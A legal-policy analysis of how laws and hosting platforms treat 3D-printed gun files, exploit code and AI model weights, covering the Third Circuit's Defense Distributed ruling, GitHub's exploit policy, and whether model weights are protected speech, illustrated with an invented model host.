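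Second, the complaint contained no facts about what the restricted files express. The plaintiffs alleged that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value "in the abstract", which the court treated as a bare conclusion. The trial judge had explained what to add and invited them to amend the complaint, but they declined.

The plaintiffs also argued that "may be used" was too vague, because a file that one programmer can use may be useless to another. Krause interpreted the phrase to cover any file that can program a printer to make a gun, whatever else it can do, and thought a jury could decide whether a file meets that test. She dismissed the claim that the law violated the Second Amendment right to bear arms, because the complaint did not allege that the law had stopped anybody from printing a gun.

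The Third Circuit did not decide whether design files for guns are speech, and noted that they may not fit the division between source code and object code. It also did not consider whether New Jersey's law targets ideas, restrains publication in advance or restricts too much. The headline of Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026), written for a campaign group that supports the law, is therefore too broad. Josh C, who edits a firearms blog, more accurately describes the ruling as being about what one plaintiff had pleaded.

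### The appeal to the Supreme Court

Wilson told Courthouse News that the company had described its files and that the ruling was "a purposeful evasion of the question". His lawyers, Blackman and Flores (2026), make a more substantial criticism in *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, arguing that the court considered function too early. They say the Supreme Court treats threats and incitement as speech, despite their practical effects, and then asks whether the government may punish them, and that it should treat code the same way. They add that the files do nothing by themselves, since printing a gun takes more software, equipment, materials and human judgement.

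They also object that plaintiffs may need expert technical detail before they can gather evidence. Flores (2026) calls this "file-by-file" pleading in an earlier filing, *Unopposed Application for an Extension of Time*. The objection is weak when the plaintiff is a company that designs guns and had been told what was missing, but stronger when the plaintiff is a volunteer who runs an archive of files written by other people.

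The plaintiffs are right that the appeals courts now disagree, because Krause openly rejected the Sixth Circuit's rule. The disagreement may not change who wins in the end, since the Second Circuit accepted that the DVD-unlocking program DeCSS was partly speech and still upheld the ban on it. But the disagreement does determine who has to produce evidence first. New Jersey would have to justify its law from the start under the Sixth Circuit's rule, but under Krause's only after the plaintiff has shown what the code expresses.

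The Third Circuit refused to rehear the case on 10 April (Knapp, 2026, *Third Circuit won't revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*). In August, the plaintiffs asked the Supreme Court to take it. New Jersey at first waived its right to respond, but the Court requested a response, and the state filed its opposition on 25 November (Supreme Court docket, *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport*, 2026). By the start of December, the justices had not announced whether they would hear the case. The Court's request for a response is a sign of some interest, but a single justice can make such a request (Edwards, 2026, *SCOTUS Directs New Jersey AG to Respond in 'Code Is Speech' Case*). If the Court declines the case, the test will bind only the federal courts of the Third Circuit, which includes Pennsylvania and Delaware as well as New Jersey.

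### What officials asked of hosts

New Jersey's attorney general followed his July 2018 letter by urging the company's internet service providers to stop dealing with the company, according to Blackman and Flores. Officials may try to persuade a provider, but the Supreme Court held in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024) that they may not coerce companies into punishing someone else's speech. A small host could struggle to tell whether a prosecutor's letter is persuasion or a threat.

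New Jersey's statute could also apply to a host directly. It defines "distribute" to include sharing a file or making it available online, whether or not anyone is paid. Edwards, who writes for a gun-rights site, warns that a host in Florida or overseas could face charges if a New Jersey resident downloads a file from its server. But when a criminal statute does not mention a state of mind, New Jersey generally requires proof that the accused acted knowingly, so a host that did not know what it was storing should be safe. Section 230 should also block a state prosecution if someone else supplied the file.

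No appeals court has decided how the second limit applies to a gun file. Defense Distributed raised a claim under the Communications Decency Act, which contains Section 230, but did not pursue it on appeal. Its case would have been a poor test of the immunity because the company designed the Liberator itself. It would have a better argument over files that members of the Second Amendment Foundation want to publish through its site.

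Defense Distributed resumed online publication in 2020 and now excludes people outside the United States, and people in New Jersey who have no federal firearms licence. A host can do this because gun law defines who may receive the files and provides for licences that the host can check.

General design-sharing sites usually ban the files instead. Thingiverse, a large library of designs for 3D printers, forbids those that contribute to making weapons. It enforced the rule loosely until December 2012, when it removed designs for several gun parts after the Sandy Hook school shooting. In July 2025, after requests from the Manhattan district attorney, it introduced automated detection of gun designs. Facebook began blocking links to gun files in 2018.

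In February 2026 California's attorney general and the San Francisco city attorney sued the Gatalog Foundation, a company called CTRLPew and three individuals. Their complaint, *People v. The Gatalog Foundation, Inc., et al*, accuses the defendants of unlawfully distributing gun code and of promoting and facilitating the manufacture of guns. The files included "Glock switches", which turn pistols into machine guns, according to the attorney general's announcement, *Ghost Gun Crackdown* (2026). The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, calls the suit an attempt by officials to enlarge their own authority at the expense of constitutional rights in *Information Warfare* (2026).

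CTRLPew asked a federal judge in Florida for temporary protection against the city attorney. Blackman and Flores report that the judge refused on 27 February because the pleadings lacked the facts that the Third Circuit's test requires. The judge applied the test, from outside the Third Circuit, within about two weeks of that court's decision.

The San Francisco City Attorney (2026) describes Gatalog as a group of websites and people who promote illegal firearm use, so these defendants are not neutral hosts. Millrace, the invented model host, would be in a similar position if it had built its site around nudifiers and published guides to using them.

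### What the laws require about purpose

Everytown Law lists California, Delaware, New Jersey and Washington as states that have acted on 3D-printed guns, and describes a bill that New York's legislature was considering in April 2026. The laws differ in what the accused must know or intend.

| Law | Conduct | Knowledge or purpose |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | Distributing a file that can program a printer to make a gun or part to an unregistered, unlicensed person in the state | The text requires no unlawful purpose |
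| California (civil penalties) | Distributing such code to most unlicensed people in the state | The distributor must know what it is doing; the law presumes a breach by sites that offer the code and encourage its use |
| New York (bill) | Distributing such files to people without state and federal licences, or possessing them | Distribution must be intentional; possession counts only with intent to make guns or share the files illegally |
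| New South Wales | Possessing a digital blueprint for a gun without authority | No unlawful purpose; the accused can prove that they did not know, and could not reasonably have known, that they had it |
| Canada | Possessing, accessing or publishing such data | The possessor must aim to make or traffic guns; the publisher must know that somebody intends to use the data for this |

Violations are easiest to prove under New Jersey's wording, because prosecutors need only show what a file can do and that the accused knowingly distributed it. This works fairly well for guns, since people rarely design a working firearm by accident. The same wording in a law on fake nudes would cover most image models, and Minnesota's nudifier law comes close to doing so.

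Canada's rule on publishing is much more lenient towards hosts. Millrace would commit an offence by storing a gun file only if it knew that somebody intended to make a gun with it. A host almost never knows this about a particular download, so the rule is better suited to a person who passes a file to an accomplice than to a public website.

The possession offence in New South Wales is the strictest for a host with servers there, because storing the file can itself be the offence. The defence protects a host that has no reason to suspect the file, but probably only until it receives a credible complaint. The British offence concerning generators of child abuse images has a similar structure.

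### Shape and function

The parts of a gun must fit together, and the holes for the trigger and hammer have to be in the right places, so a site can compare the shape of an uploaded design with the shapes of known gun parts. It may find a match even if the uploader renamed the file or changed the outside of the part. But an uploader may avoid detection by putting the design in an encrypted archive or splitting it into harmless-looking pieces, and the check may wrongly flag a toy or film prop that looks like a real gun from outside.

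Model weights have no comparable shape. Two people who train adapters on the same photographs can end up with quite different numbers, so Millrace could not compare a new file with known ones in this way. Running the file would show what it can do. That is enough to judge a gun part, but not File A, the general image editor.

File D, the adapter for undressing people, resembles a gun file because it has one function, which its maker intended. The case for restricting it is stronger in one respect. A printed gun can be lawful to own in much of the United States, and its maker can at least argue for a constitutional right to make it, but File D has no evident lawful use. A ban on File D could therefore omit the licences that gun laws rely on, though Millrace would then have no simple rule for screening visitors, such as asking for a licence number.

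File A is more like the printer than the gun file, because both File A and the printer make whatever the user asks for. In January 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, proposed that makers of 3D printers build in technology to block the printing of gun parts. Her proposal resembles the safeguards that the EU expects of general image tools and has the same weakness, since a printer's owner may be able to replace the software that controls it.

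## How are hosts of exploit code treated?

Lawmakers and hosts generally treat exploit code more leniently than gun files, although criminals use it every day. Most laws on hacking tools punish supplying them for crime but leave room for publishing them to improve security. GitHub allows exploit code for research and reserves the right to restrict it while attackers are using the site to deliver it. A model host could copy much of that policy. But an exploit becomes much less useful once software makers fix the flaw it targets, and no similar fix can protect a woman's photograph from misuse by a model.

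### Why defenders publish attacks

A *vulnerability* is a software flaw that lets someone do what the software's owner did not intend, such as read private files. An *exploit* is code that uses the flaw. Researchers often publish a *proof of concept*, an exploit that shows the flaw is real. Once the software's maker issues a *patch*, or corrective update, the exploit stops working against everyone who installs the patch. A *zero-day* is a flaw that becomes known, or that attackers start using, before a patch exists.

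Defenders run exploits against their own systems to check whether a patch worked, and study them to write software that recognises an attack. GitHub's *A policy proposal on our approach to deepfake tools and responsible AI* (2024) gives these uses as a reason to allow such code even though people can abuse it. Published code also saves attackers the work of writing their own. The usual compromise is coordinated disclosure, in which a researcher tells the maker first and publishes after a fix. Microsoft's *A shared responsibility* (2026) calls this the industry standard, but it depends on the maker responding to the researcher's report.

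### Laws on hacking tools

The Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, a 2001 treaty that many countries outside Europe have joined, requires its members to punish illegal access, interception, and interference with data or systems. Article 6 also requires them to punish anyone who intentionally and without right supplies a program "designed or adapted primarily" for one of those crimes, intending that somebody use it for that purpose (Council of Europe, 2025). Its second paragraph excludes people with other purposes, such as "authorised testing or protection of a computer system".

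According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2001), the drafters debated this wording at length. They thought a ban limited to tools made exclusively for crime would be almost impossible to enforce, and a ban on every tool that could be used for crime would make guilt depend on intent alone. They settled on tools made "primarily" for crime, expecting this to usually exclude dual-use tools. They also meant "making available" to cover compiling links to forbidden tools, so an archive that doesn't store the tools itself could fall under the article.

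The design test works less well for exploits than for most tools. A password checker has both ordinary and criminal uses, but an exploit breaks into a computer whether a defender or an attacker runs it. The difference is whether the computer's owner agreed. The requirement of criminal intent therefore matters more for exploits than the word "primarily" in the design test.

Under section 3A of the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by supplying any "article" with the intention that someone use it for a computer crime, or merely "believing that it is likely" that someone will. The article need not be designed for crime. The definition in UNODC's *Making, supplying or obtaining articles for use in offence* includes any program or electronic data, so model weights would qualify.

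Read literally, the second version covers a researcher who publishes a working exploit while criminals are attacking the same flaw, since the researcher can hardly doubt that some of them will use it. Crown Prosecution Service guidance softens this by having prosecutors consider whether the maker developed the article for crime and whether it has a substantial base of legitimate users. This is something like a design-purpose test, but it exists only as guidance to prosecutors. Section 3A also has no exemption of its own for hosts, unlike the British offences on nudifiers and child abuse generators. A host that knows only that some of its files are dangerous probably has no belief about any one of them, but a credible report that attackers are using a particular file could change that.

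Germany's version is narrower. Section 202c of the Criminal Code, added in 2007, punishes anyone who prepares certain computer crimes by making or distributing programs "whose purpose" is to commit them. Some German programmers took security tools offline when it came into force. The managing director of a security company, a university lecturer and a user of network tools then complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In May 2009 the Court declined to hear them because they ran no real risk of prosecution, but it explained how to read the section:

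- Somebody must have developed or modified the program with the intention of using it for such crimes.
- That intention must have shown itself outwardly, so a prosecutor cannot rely on guesses about the maker's thoughts.
- It is not enough that a program is suitable for crime, or even especially suitable.

The Court accepted that a security tester might obtain genuine malware, which meets this description. But the tester commits no offence if the system's owner has agreed to the test, because the tester is not preparing a crime.

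Article 11 of the UN Convention against Cybercrime, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024, largely copies the Budapest wording, including "designed or adapted primarily" and the exclusion for authorised testing. The exclusion helps a company that hires testers more than a researcher who examines a product uninvited. In a 2022 book chapter, written while states were still discussing the treaty, the law scholar Guinchard doubted that the proposed safe harbour for researchers would bring legal certainty, because technical and legal ideas of authorisation differ.

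Suppose a shopkeeper sells the password checker to a man who has talked about getting into his former employer's accounts. The Budapest article probably does not cover the sale, because the program was designed for administrators. Section 202c does not cover it either, for the same reason, though the shopkeeper might be liable as an accomplice if the man gets into the accounts. Section 3A covers the sale if the shopkeeper believes that the man will probably use the program to do so.

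American law has no general offence of publishing exploit code. When the United States joined the Budapest Convention, it reserved the right not to apply the convention's main offence on hacking tools to programs made to damage data or systems. An American host therefore decides what to remove mostly under its own terms of service.

### GitHub and the Exchange exploit

On 2 March 2021 Microsoft issued emergency patches for flaws in its Exchange email server software that attackers were already exploiting. About a week later a researcher posted a proof-of-concept exploit on GitHub, which Microsoft owns. GitHub removed it within hours, explaining that it targeted a recently disclosed flaw that attackers were exploiting.

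Many security researchers objected. Tenable, a security company, argued in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community* that the removal kept defenders from analysing the exploit while attackers were breaking into Exchange servers on a large scale, and that it was foolish to expect removal to put the code out of reach. Removal could not stop skilled attackers, who had working exploits before the researcher did. But it may have slowed the many others who needed someone else's code, and even a few days' delay gives administrators time to install a patch. The critics also had reason to be suspicious, since Microsoft owned GitHub and had made the faulty product.

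In April GitHub asked for comments on draft rules in *A call for feedback on our policies around exploits and malware* (2021). Its security chief, Mike Hanley, said the draft separated "actively harmful content" from "at-rest code" that supports research, according to SecurityWeek. Researchers found the wording too broad. Hanley conceded in *Updates to our policies regarding exploits, malware, and vulnerability research* (2021) that readers could have taken the draft as hostile to dual-use projects. The June revision expressly permitted such projects and added a right of appeal.

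The revised rules forbid using GitHub "in direct support of unlawful attacks" that cause technical harm. The Hacker News (2021) reported that such harm means overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss, where the content had no dual-use purpose before the abuse. A person may post malware on GitHub for others to study, but may not store it there for infected computers to fetch.

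As of July 2026, GitHub still assumes that people who post research have good intentions. In rare cases of very widespread abuse, it may restrict dual-use content to disrupt an attack that is being delivered through the site. It usually does this by requiring a login, and removes the content only as a last resort. Restrictions are temporary where feasible and apply to one instance of the content, not every copy. GitHub notifies the project's owner where possible. It also recommends that owners clearly label harmful content and give a contact address for complaints.

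GitHub extends none of this leniency to npm, its registry of ready-made JavaScript packages. It regards npm as a place for installing and running code, not for research.

### Exploits in 2026

In spring 2026 a researcher calling themselves Nightmare Eclipse published working exploits for six flaws in Windows and related Microsoft products over about six weeks. They had not reported the flaws to Microsoft first, and blamed the company for mishandling earlier reports. Expert Insights' *Six Windows Zero-Days Dropped Without Warning Show the Cracks in Coordinated Disclosure* (2026) reports that attackers used at least three of the exploits within days.

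GitHub removed the researcher's account in late May. The researcher moved the code to GitLab, which blocked the new account, according to The Hacker News (2026). Notebookcheck (2026) reports that GitLab blocked it for hosting "weaponized" zero-day code. GitLab's published rules allow malware for research if the project names its author and purpose, includes details that staff can verify, and keeps malicious files in password-protected archives. A password printed beside an archive prevents someone from running the file by accident but does not stop an attacker.

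GitHub's reasons for removing the whole account are unclear. Attackers were using three of the exploits, which is the situation its policy addresses, but the policy provides for restricting particular content, preferably by requiring a login rather than deleting it. The researcher complained that the company had wiped the account "just like that". Microsoft then made the dispute worse by saying in a blog post that its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and "those that enable their criminal activity", which many researchers read as a threat. The Record's *Microsoft says it will not pursue security researchers after zero-day backlash* reports that on 1 June the company said it had no intention of pursuing people for publishing research. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Tries to Calm Legal Threat Fears After Zero-Day Disclosure Backlash* reports that Florian Roth of the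 security company Nextron Systems thought both sides might have been unreasonable, but called deleting the repositories a mistake whose damage went far beyond one researcher.

AI makes such episodes more likely because it makes flaws easier to find. In June another anonymous researcher released exploits for at least 15 products without warning their makers, and credited AI models including GPT-5.5 Codex with helping to find the flaws. SC Media's *Anonymous researcher dumps zero-day exploits for multiple software products* (2026) reports that attackers were already using at least two of the exploits, though some of the other findings turned out to be minor, and that the GitHub repository has since disappeared.

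OpenAI restricted the model itself, limiting GPT-6 Astra to reviewing and patching code after tests in which it developed exploits, including two for zero-days, according to The Hacker News' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 100% on ExploitBench as OpenAI Blocks PoC Exploit Requests* (2026). Millrace, the invented host, could not impose such a limit on a downloadable model with the same skill. The design tests would not cover that model either, because people make general coding models mostly to write ordinary software, though the tests could cover an adapter advertised for breaking into other people's computers.

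If models soon let anyone write an exploit from the description of a flaw, removing published exploits will achieve less. But attackers will also need less time to write an exploit after each disclosure, which strengthens the case for briefly restricting exploit code while people install the patch. Which of these effects is larger probably depends on how quickly defenders use the same models to write patches.

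### What a model host could borrow

GitHub has proposed treating deepfake tools like exploits, allowing dual-use projects and banning those that their makers design or promote for abuse. For Millrace, that would mean keeping File A, the general image editor, and removing File D, the adapter for undressing people. Millrace would rely on what the uploader has outwardly shown, much as the German court required. If a file's page were blank, a host that assumed good intentions would have to leave the file up. GitLab's conditions reverse that assumption by requiring the uploader to explain the project before the exception applies. They would exclude most of the archive folders that Wang and colleagues found on Hugging Face. But anyone can write "for research only", and an honest hobbyist may not bother to write anything.

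The timing of GitHub's restrictions is harder to apply to File B, the adapter trained on a private woman's face. An exploit is most dangerous in the weeks around its disclosure and becomes less so as people update their software, so GitHub can lift a restriction without much risk. The adapter does not become safer with time. The woman also needs Millrace to remove every copy it can find, whereas GitHub's policy expressly leaves copies alone. GitHub's list of technical harms would have to change completely, since a fake nude causes neither downtime nor data loss.

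A temporary restriction suits File A better. If schools reported that pupils were misusing it, Millrace could require a login until the uploader supplied a safer version, much as it might under the Australian rules. It could then reopen the page with the new file and leave the old one behind the login, where researchers could still get it.

The distinction between GitHub and npm also resembles the one between storing a model and running it on a demonstration page. A stored file serves people who want to study or adapt the model, while a demonstration page lets visitors use it directly. A host could offer a risky image model for download under conditions but refuse to run it for visitors. GitHub's assumption of good intentions is much harder to justify for a page with an upload button and no filter.

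Offering appeals would take a host little work compared with testing, and appeals matter for models because other developers build on them. GitHub's process is limited because the company hears appeals against its own decisions. Researchers who suspected Microsoft of protecting Exchange had no reason to trust an appeal decided by a Microsoft subsidiary. Hugging Face could face the same suspicion if Nvidia, which publishes its own models, completes its purchase of the site and the site then restricts a competitor's model. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets uploaders take a larger platform's decision to an independent body, and a host could offer the same option worldwide.

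## Are model weights protected speech?

No American appeals court appears to have decided whether model weights are speech, and scholars disagree. The answer determines how good a reason a government needs before it can order a host to remove a model. Section 230 and the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) protect the hosting of "information", a wider category than speech, so a host's safe harbour doesn't depend on the answer. In Europe the right to free expression probably covers publishing weights, but governments can limit that right more easily than in the United States.

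The First Amendment restrains governments, not companies, so if Millrace, the invented host, deletes File A under its own terms of service, the uploader has no constitutional claim against it, even if weights are protected speech.

### Numbers that nobody reads

In 2024, the Center for Democracy and Technology, Mozilla and others relied on the encryption cases to warn the US government that export controls on published weights could interfere with scientific discussion. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, replied that those cases protected source code because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another. He printed the source code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone with basic knowledge of the programming language could follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could learn nothing from the weights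 without running or analysing them. People distribute weights mainly so that a computer can do something with them.

Scientists publish data that nobody reads in raw form, such as the output of a seismograph, and model weights could be seen as similar. Rozenshtein accepts that weights are in a sense a compressed version of their training data, but argues that people rarely use them to describe anything.

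Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein (2024) argue in *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* that nobody writes model weights. The Supreme Court has treated conduct as expression when a person means to convey a particular message and the audience is likely to understand it. The three scholars say a general model fails both parts of this test, because its developers build it to answer questions they know nothing about and to give opinions they may not share. They regard such models as tools for expression, which get some protection but less than speech itself. In a separate article, Salib (2024) compares a model's outputs to a child's speech, which does not express her parents' thoughts.

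Scholars disagree about which parts of an AI system the First Amendment protects. Atkinson, Hwang and Morrison argue in *Intentionally Unintentional* (2025) that even a model's outputs are not speech, because the model intends nothing, and that users therefore have no speech right to receive them. Trevino and Nikolich treat the distribution of weights as conduct in *Securing the Weights* (2026), but accept that people may have a right to receive what a model produces. Mark and Scher argue in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) that the First Amendment may protect algorithms or outputs to some degree, but probably not weights.

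Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. The First Amendment would apply if someone published weights as a protest against AI regulation, though the government could still win. A ban on weights might also violate the rights of people who need them to use a model, just as a state could not ban a video game because nobody reads its machine code. He thinks this second exception seldom matters, since most people use models through the cloud. It matters more on a site like Millrace, because many of the adapters there are not available through any online service, and some users want to run a model without a company monitoring them.

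### The case for protection

*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) argues that the debate has confused algorithms with data. The program that runs a model is a set of instructions, and courts give governments considerable freedom to restrict instructions, such as those for making illegal drugs. The weights are the data that the program works on, and in a language model they encode an enormous collection of human speech. Developers decide what goes into that collection, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would give quite different answers from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. The Supreme Court treats selecting and arranging other people's speech as expression.

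Paradis does not think it matters that nobody can read model weights. Nobody can read the etchings on a CD either, and the First Amendment still protects the music. A CD reproduces one particular work and a model usually doesn't, but Paradis finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference decisive. The argument covers only language models. It could probably extend to image models, since photographs and drawings are also expressive, but Paradis assumes that a protein-folding model gets only the protection that scientific data gets.

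The comparison with a CD is a good answer to the objection that weights are unreadable numbers. The comparison with an editor is weaker, because a newspaper's readers see the articles its editor chose, whereas people who download a model don't see its training collection. Developers may also hesitate to use the argument, because in copyright cases they say that a model holds statistical patterns and not other people's works. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that a model is made of speech. They could still argue that their own choices are expressive even if the model copies no one's work.

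Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, argues from the rights of the audience. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the Post Office hold back foreign communist propaganda until the addressee returned a card asking for it. Barthold reasons that people who have a right to receive such propaganda also have a right to receive text from a chatbot. But in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), where a mother sued over the suicide of her teenage son, who had been talking to a chatbot, a federal trial judge in Florida was not persuaded that "words strung together by an LLM" are speech. The parties settled, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

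Barthold defends outputs, not weights, but a court that accepted his argument would have to ask whether a state could evade it by banning the file instead of the text. The Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argues that the First Amendment limits the government's power over both the publication and the use of open models. The policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi's *The Once And Future Fable #5*, wants courts to protect the creation, distribution and use of advanced AI, but says its defenders need to move beyond the slogan "code is speech". That seems right, because critics can answer the slogan by saying that nobody reads weights, but the interests of users and audiences do not depend on anyone reading them.

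### Three uploads and the Third Circuit's test

Under the Third Circuit's test from the case about 3D-printed gun files, First Amendment coverage depends on the code's technical nature, use, audience, purpose and message. The test may not last, because Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court whether communicative code is covered "without more" or only with additional signs of expression.

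The uploader of File A, the general image editor, would probably fail to show that its weights are protected speech. The weights resemble machine code, its users give instructions to a computer, and the file contains no message of its own. It is more like the aeronautical charts in Krause's opinion than like a book. Users who make pictures with it could still claim that a ban burdens their own expression, and the uploader's failure would not necessarily defeat that claim.

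Suppose a university team uploads ten versions of a language model, saved at different stages of training, with a paper explaining when the model picked up a particular bias. The numbers are no more readable than before, but the team is addressing other researchers. They compare the versions to check its claims, and the paper tells them what to look for. This makes the case for coverage much stronger. A government lawyer could answer with another of Orin Kerr's examples, which Rozenshtein also uses. Handing someone a padlock is the best way to explain how it works, but that does not make the padlock speech. The team could reply that it published the versions as evidence for an argument, which is not why people sell padlocks. A court might still protect the paper and allow a restriction on the weights.

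**An adapter with one purpose.** File D, the adapter for undressing people, has a weak claim to protection on nearly every factor. Its page makes its function obvious, and the uploader has no evident idea to communicate. But a single purpose can also help an uploader's claim. The model of Xi Jinping's singing voice that Hugging Face removed in 2023 was well suited to satire, and a description explaining the joke would be evidence of an expressive purpose. It also helps File C, the cartoon adapter, that it exists to make drawings, though copyright limits what people may do with them.

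Few uploaders consider a possible lawsuit when they describe their files. If a state orders Millrace to remove a folder of unlabelled adapters, Millrace will have little evidence of what any of them communicates. Where an adapter has a description, that text is ordinary speech, so a narrow order would require Millrace to remove only the file.

### What each level of scrutiny would allow

If the First Amendment does not cover weights, a removal law needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim, and courts nearly always find one. If it does cover them, the law must usually pass a stricter test. Under *intermediate scrutiny*, the law cannot restrict much more speech than necessary. The ban on DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs, passed this test. Under *strict scrutiny*, the law must have a compelling aim and use the least restrictive effective means.

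On a Lawfare podcast, the law professor Eugene Volokh said that once the First Amendment applies, the first question is usually whether the government is restricting something because of what it communicates. This question is difficult for nudifiers. Unlike DeCSS, which did harm whether or not it communicated anything, File D does harm because of what its pictures show, so its uploader could argue that a ban targets content and requires strict scrutiny. The state would answer that it is preventing an invasion of privacy, which does not depend on anyone's opinion of the picture.

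A ban might survive even strict scrutiny. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court applied that test and upheld a law against distributing private sexual images without consent. But File D is not itself an image, so a state would also have to explain why it cannot just punish the people who make and share the fakes. The state could argue that these people are often anonymous and that the file has no evident lawful use.

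These are the likely results for three kinds of law that Millrace might face:

| Law | Weights not covered | Intermediate scrutiny | Strict scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove a tool made for undressing real people, after notice | Valid | Probably valid | Possibly valid |
| Remove any model that can undress people | Valid | Uncertain; depends on how many ordinary editors it removes | Probably invalid |
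| Obtain a licence before publishing any image model | Valid | Doubtful without clear criteria, deadlines and court review | Almost certainly invalid |

The second law resembles Minnesota's nudifier law, which xAI is challenging. The third is a prior restraint. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, the Supreme Court required a censor to decide quickly, go to court promptly and bear the burden of proof. Vagle recommends similar safeguards for any licensing of weights. They would burden the government relatively little, since deadlines and appeals are good practice anyway, and they would make the licensing system more likely to survive if a court later decided that weights are speech.

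A state cannot use the weakest test to suppress a viewpoint. Salib and colleagues, who generally defend safety rules for AI, agree that courts should strike down a law forbidding AI systems to criticise the government. Krause describes a similar limit in *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), where the Supreme Court struck down restrictions on selling data about doctors' prescriptions. Even assuming the data was a mere commodity, the Court objected that the state was trying to silence marketing messages it disliked. A law against models that mock politicians would be flawed for the same reason.

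The level of scrutiny also affects what a host must know. In *Smith v. California* (1959), which Barthold cites, the Supreme Court reversed a bookseller's conviction for possessing an obscene book because the law did not require him to know what was in it. The Court feared that booksellers would stock only what they had inspected. If weights are speech, a law that penalises Millrace for every harmful upload, regardless of what it knew, has the same problem on a much larger scale. A law that applies only after a specific notice mostly avoids this problem.

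It is harder to predict how courts would treat login rules. The postcard requirement in *Lamont* was a small burden, but the Court thought it would deter people who did not want officials to know what they read. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), however, the Court applied intermediate scrutiny and allowed Texas to make pornography sites check their visitors' ages. A rule that makes adults identify themselves before downloading File A would fall somewhere between the two cases, since it would aim to deter misuse, not to keep out children.

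According to von Sohsten's *Is Code Protected Speech?*, the Fifth Circuit temporarily left the federal restriction on gun files in place during an earlier lawsuit because nobody can recall files once they are online. Wrongly allowing their release would do permanent harm, while a wrongly continued restriction would end with the case. The same reasoning would favour the government in a dispute over temporary restrictions on new weights. It would have less force for File A if thousands of people already had copies. A delay of several years can also defeat the purpose of publishing research.

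### The host's right to choose

A host may have speech rights of its own, even if the files it stores are not speech. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court considered laws in Florida and Texas that limited how large social media companies could remove or demote posts. It sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But the majority said that a company expresses itself when it compiles and organises other people's posts in a feed such as Facebook's, and that a state may not interfere just to create what it considers a better balance of views.

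If a state barred Millrace from removing any lawful model, Millrace could argue that its home page, recommendations and content rules amount to a curated collection. The state could reply that *Moody* concerned collections of *speech*, and that refusing to store a tool is more like refusing to stock a brand of drill. It could also cite *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), in which the Court held that law schools were not speaking when they let military recruiters hold interviews on campus. Millrace's case would be stronger for its home page, where staff choose and describe files, than for a search index that lists everything. Justice Barrett suggested in *Moody* that a company might also have a weaker claim if it leaves its choices to an AI tool.

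A host's right to choose what it carries does not help much against removal laws. A bookshop's selection is expressive, but the shop still cannot stock an illegal book. Relying on *Moody* can also hurt a host. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the Third Circuit cited it in treating recommendations as TikTok's own speech, and so outside Section 230. If Millrace told a court that its "trending" list was its own expression, a plaintiff in Pennsylvania might use that statement against it in a suit over a file on the list.

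### The European answer

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to "receive and impart information and ideas". A government may limit that freedom if the limit has a basis in law, serves an aim listed in the article, such as preventing crime or protecting other people's rights, and is "necessary in a democratic society". The last condition means the limit must be proportionate. European judges therefore have less reason to argue over whether a file counts as speech, because most of their analysis concerns whether the restriction is justified.

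In *Neij and Sunde Kolmisoppi v. Sweden* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights considered a complaint from the founders of the file-sharing site The Pirate Bay, who had received prison sentences in Sweden for helping users to infringe copyright. The court accepted that Article 10 applied, because the founders had given other people the means to share information. But it rejected their complaint, because the state had to protect copyright owners and the material did not have the special protection given to political debate. Millrace could probably invoke Article 10 for File D but would very probably lose.

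Article 10 restricts the methods a government can use. A Turkish court blocked all of Google Sites to stop one page, and the owner of an unrelated academic site won his case in *Ahmet Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012). A country that blocked Hugging Face because of a few nudifiers would face the same legal problem.

Victims also have rights under the Convention. In *K.U. v. Finland* (2008), someone placed a sexual advertisement on a dating site in the name of a 12-year-old boy, and Finnish law gave the police no way to make the provider identify the person. The Court held that Finland had violated Article 8 by failing to protect the boy's private life. A European government may therefore have to act against some abuse, whereas the American Constitution generally does not require governments to protect people from one another.

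The Human Rights Act 1998 requires a British minister who introduces a bill to state whether it is compatible with the Convention. When the Home Secretary stated in 2025 that the Crime and Policing Bill was compatible, the bill already included the offence of making or supplying generators of child abuse images. Ministers justified the offence by pointing to offenders who adapt ordinary models to make such images. That reasoning fits two aims that Article 10 recognises, preventing crime and protecting children.

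A court would then have to decide whether the British offences are proportionate. The offences include defences, and a host is liable only if it knows about the file, both of which would help the government. An uploader would be most likely to succeed if a prosecutor used the nudifier offence against a general model.

European law also gives uploaders some protection against the host. Article 14 of the DSA requires a host to apply its terms of service with due regard to users' fundamental rights, including freedom of expression. Millrace can still delete File D in minutes. If it deleted a satirical voice model after an embassy complained, the uploader could raise Article 14 in a complaint or in court without having to prove that weights are speech in the American sense.

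### Information and speech

The safe harbours do not depend on whether a file is speech. In Section 230, "publisher or speaker" describes the role that a lawsuit assigns to the host, while the material only has to be *information*. The section's next paragraph confirms this by protecting a host that in good faith removes material it considers objectionable, "whether or not such material is constitutionally protected". Congress evidently expected hosts to handle material that the First Amendment does not protect.

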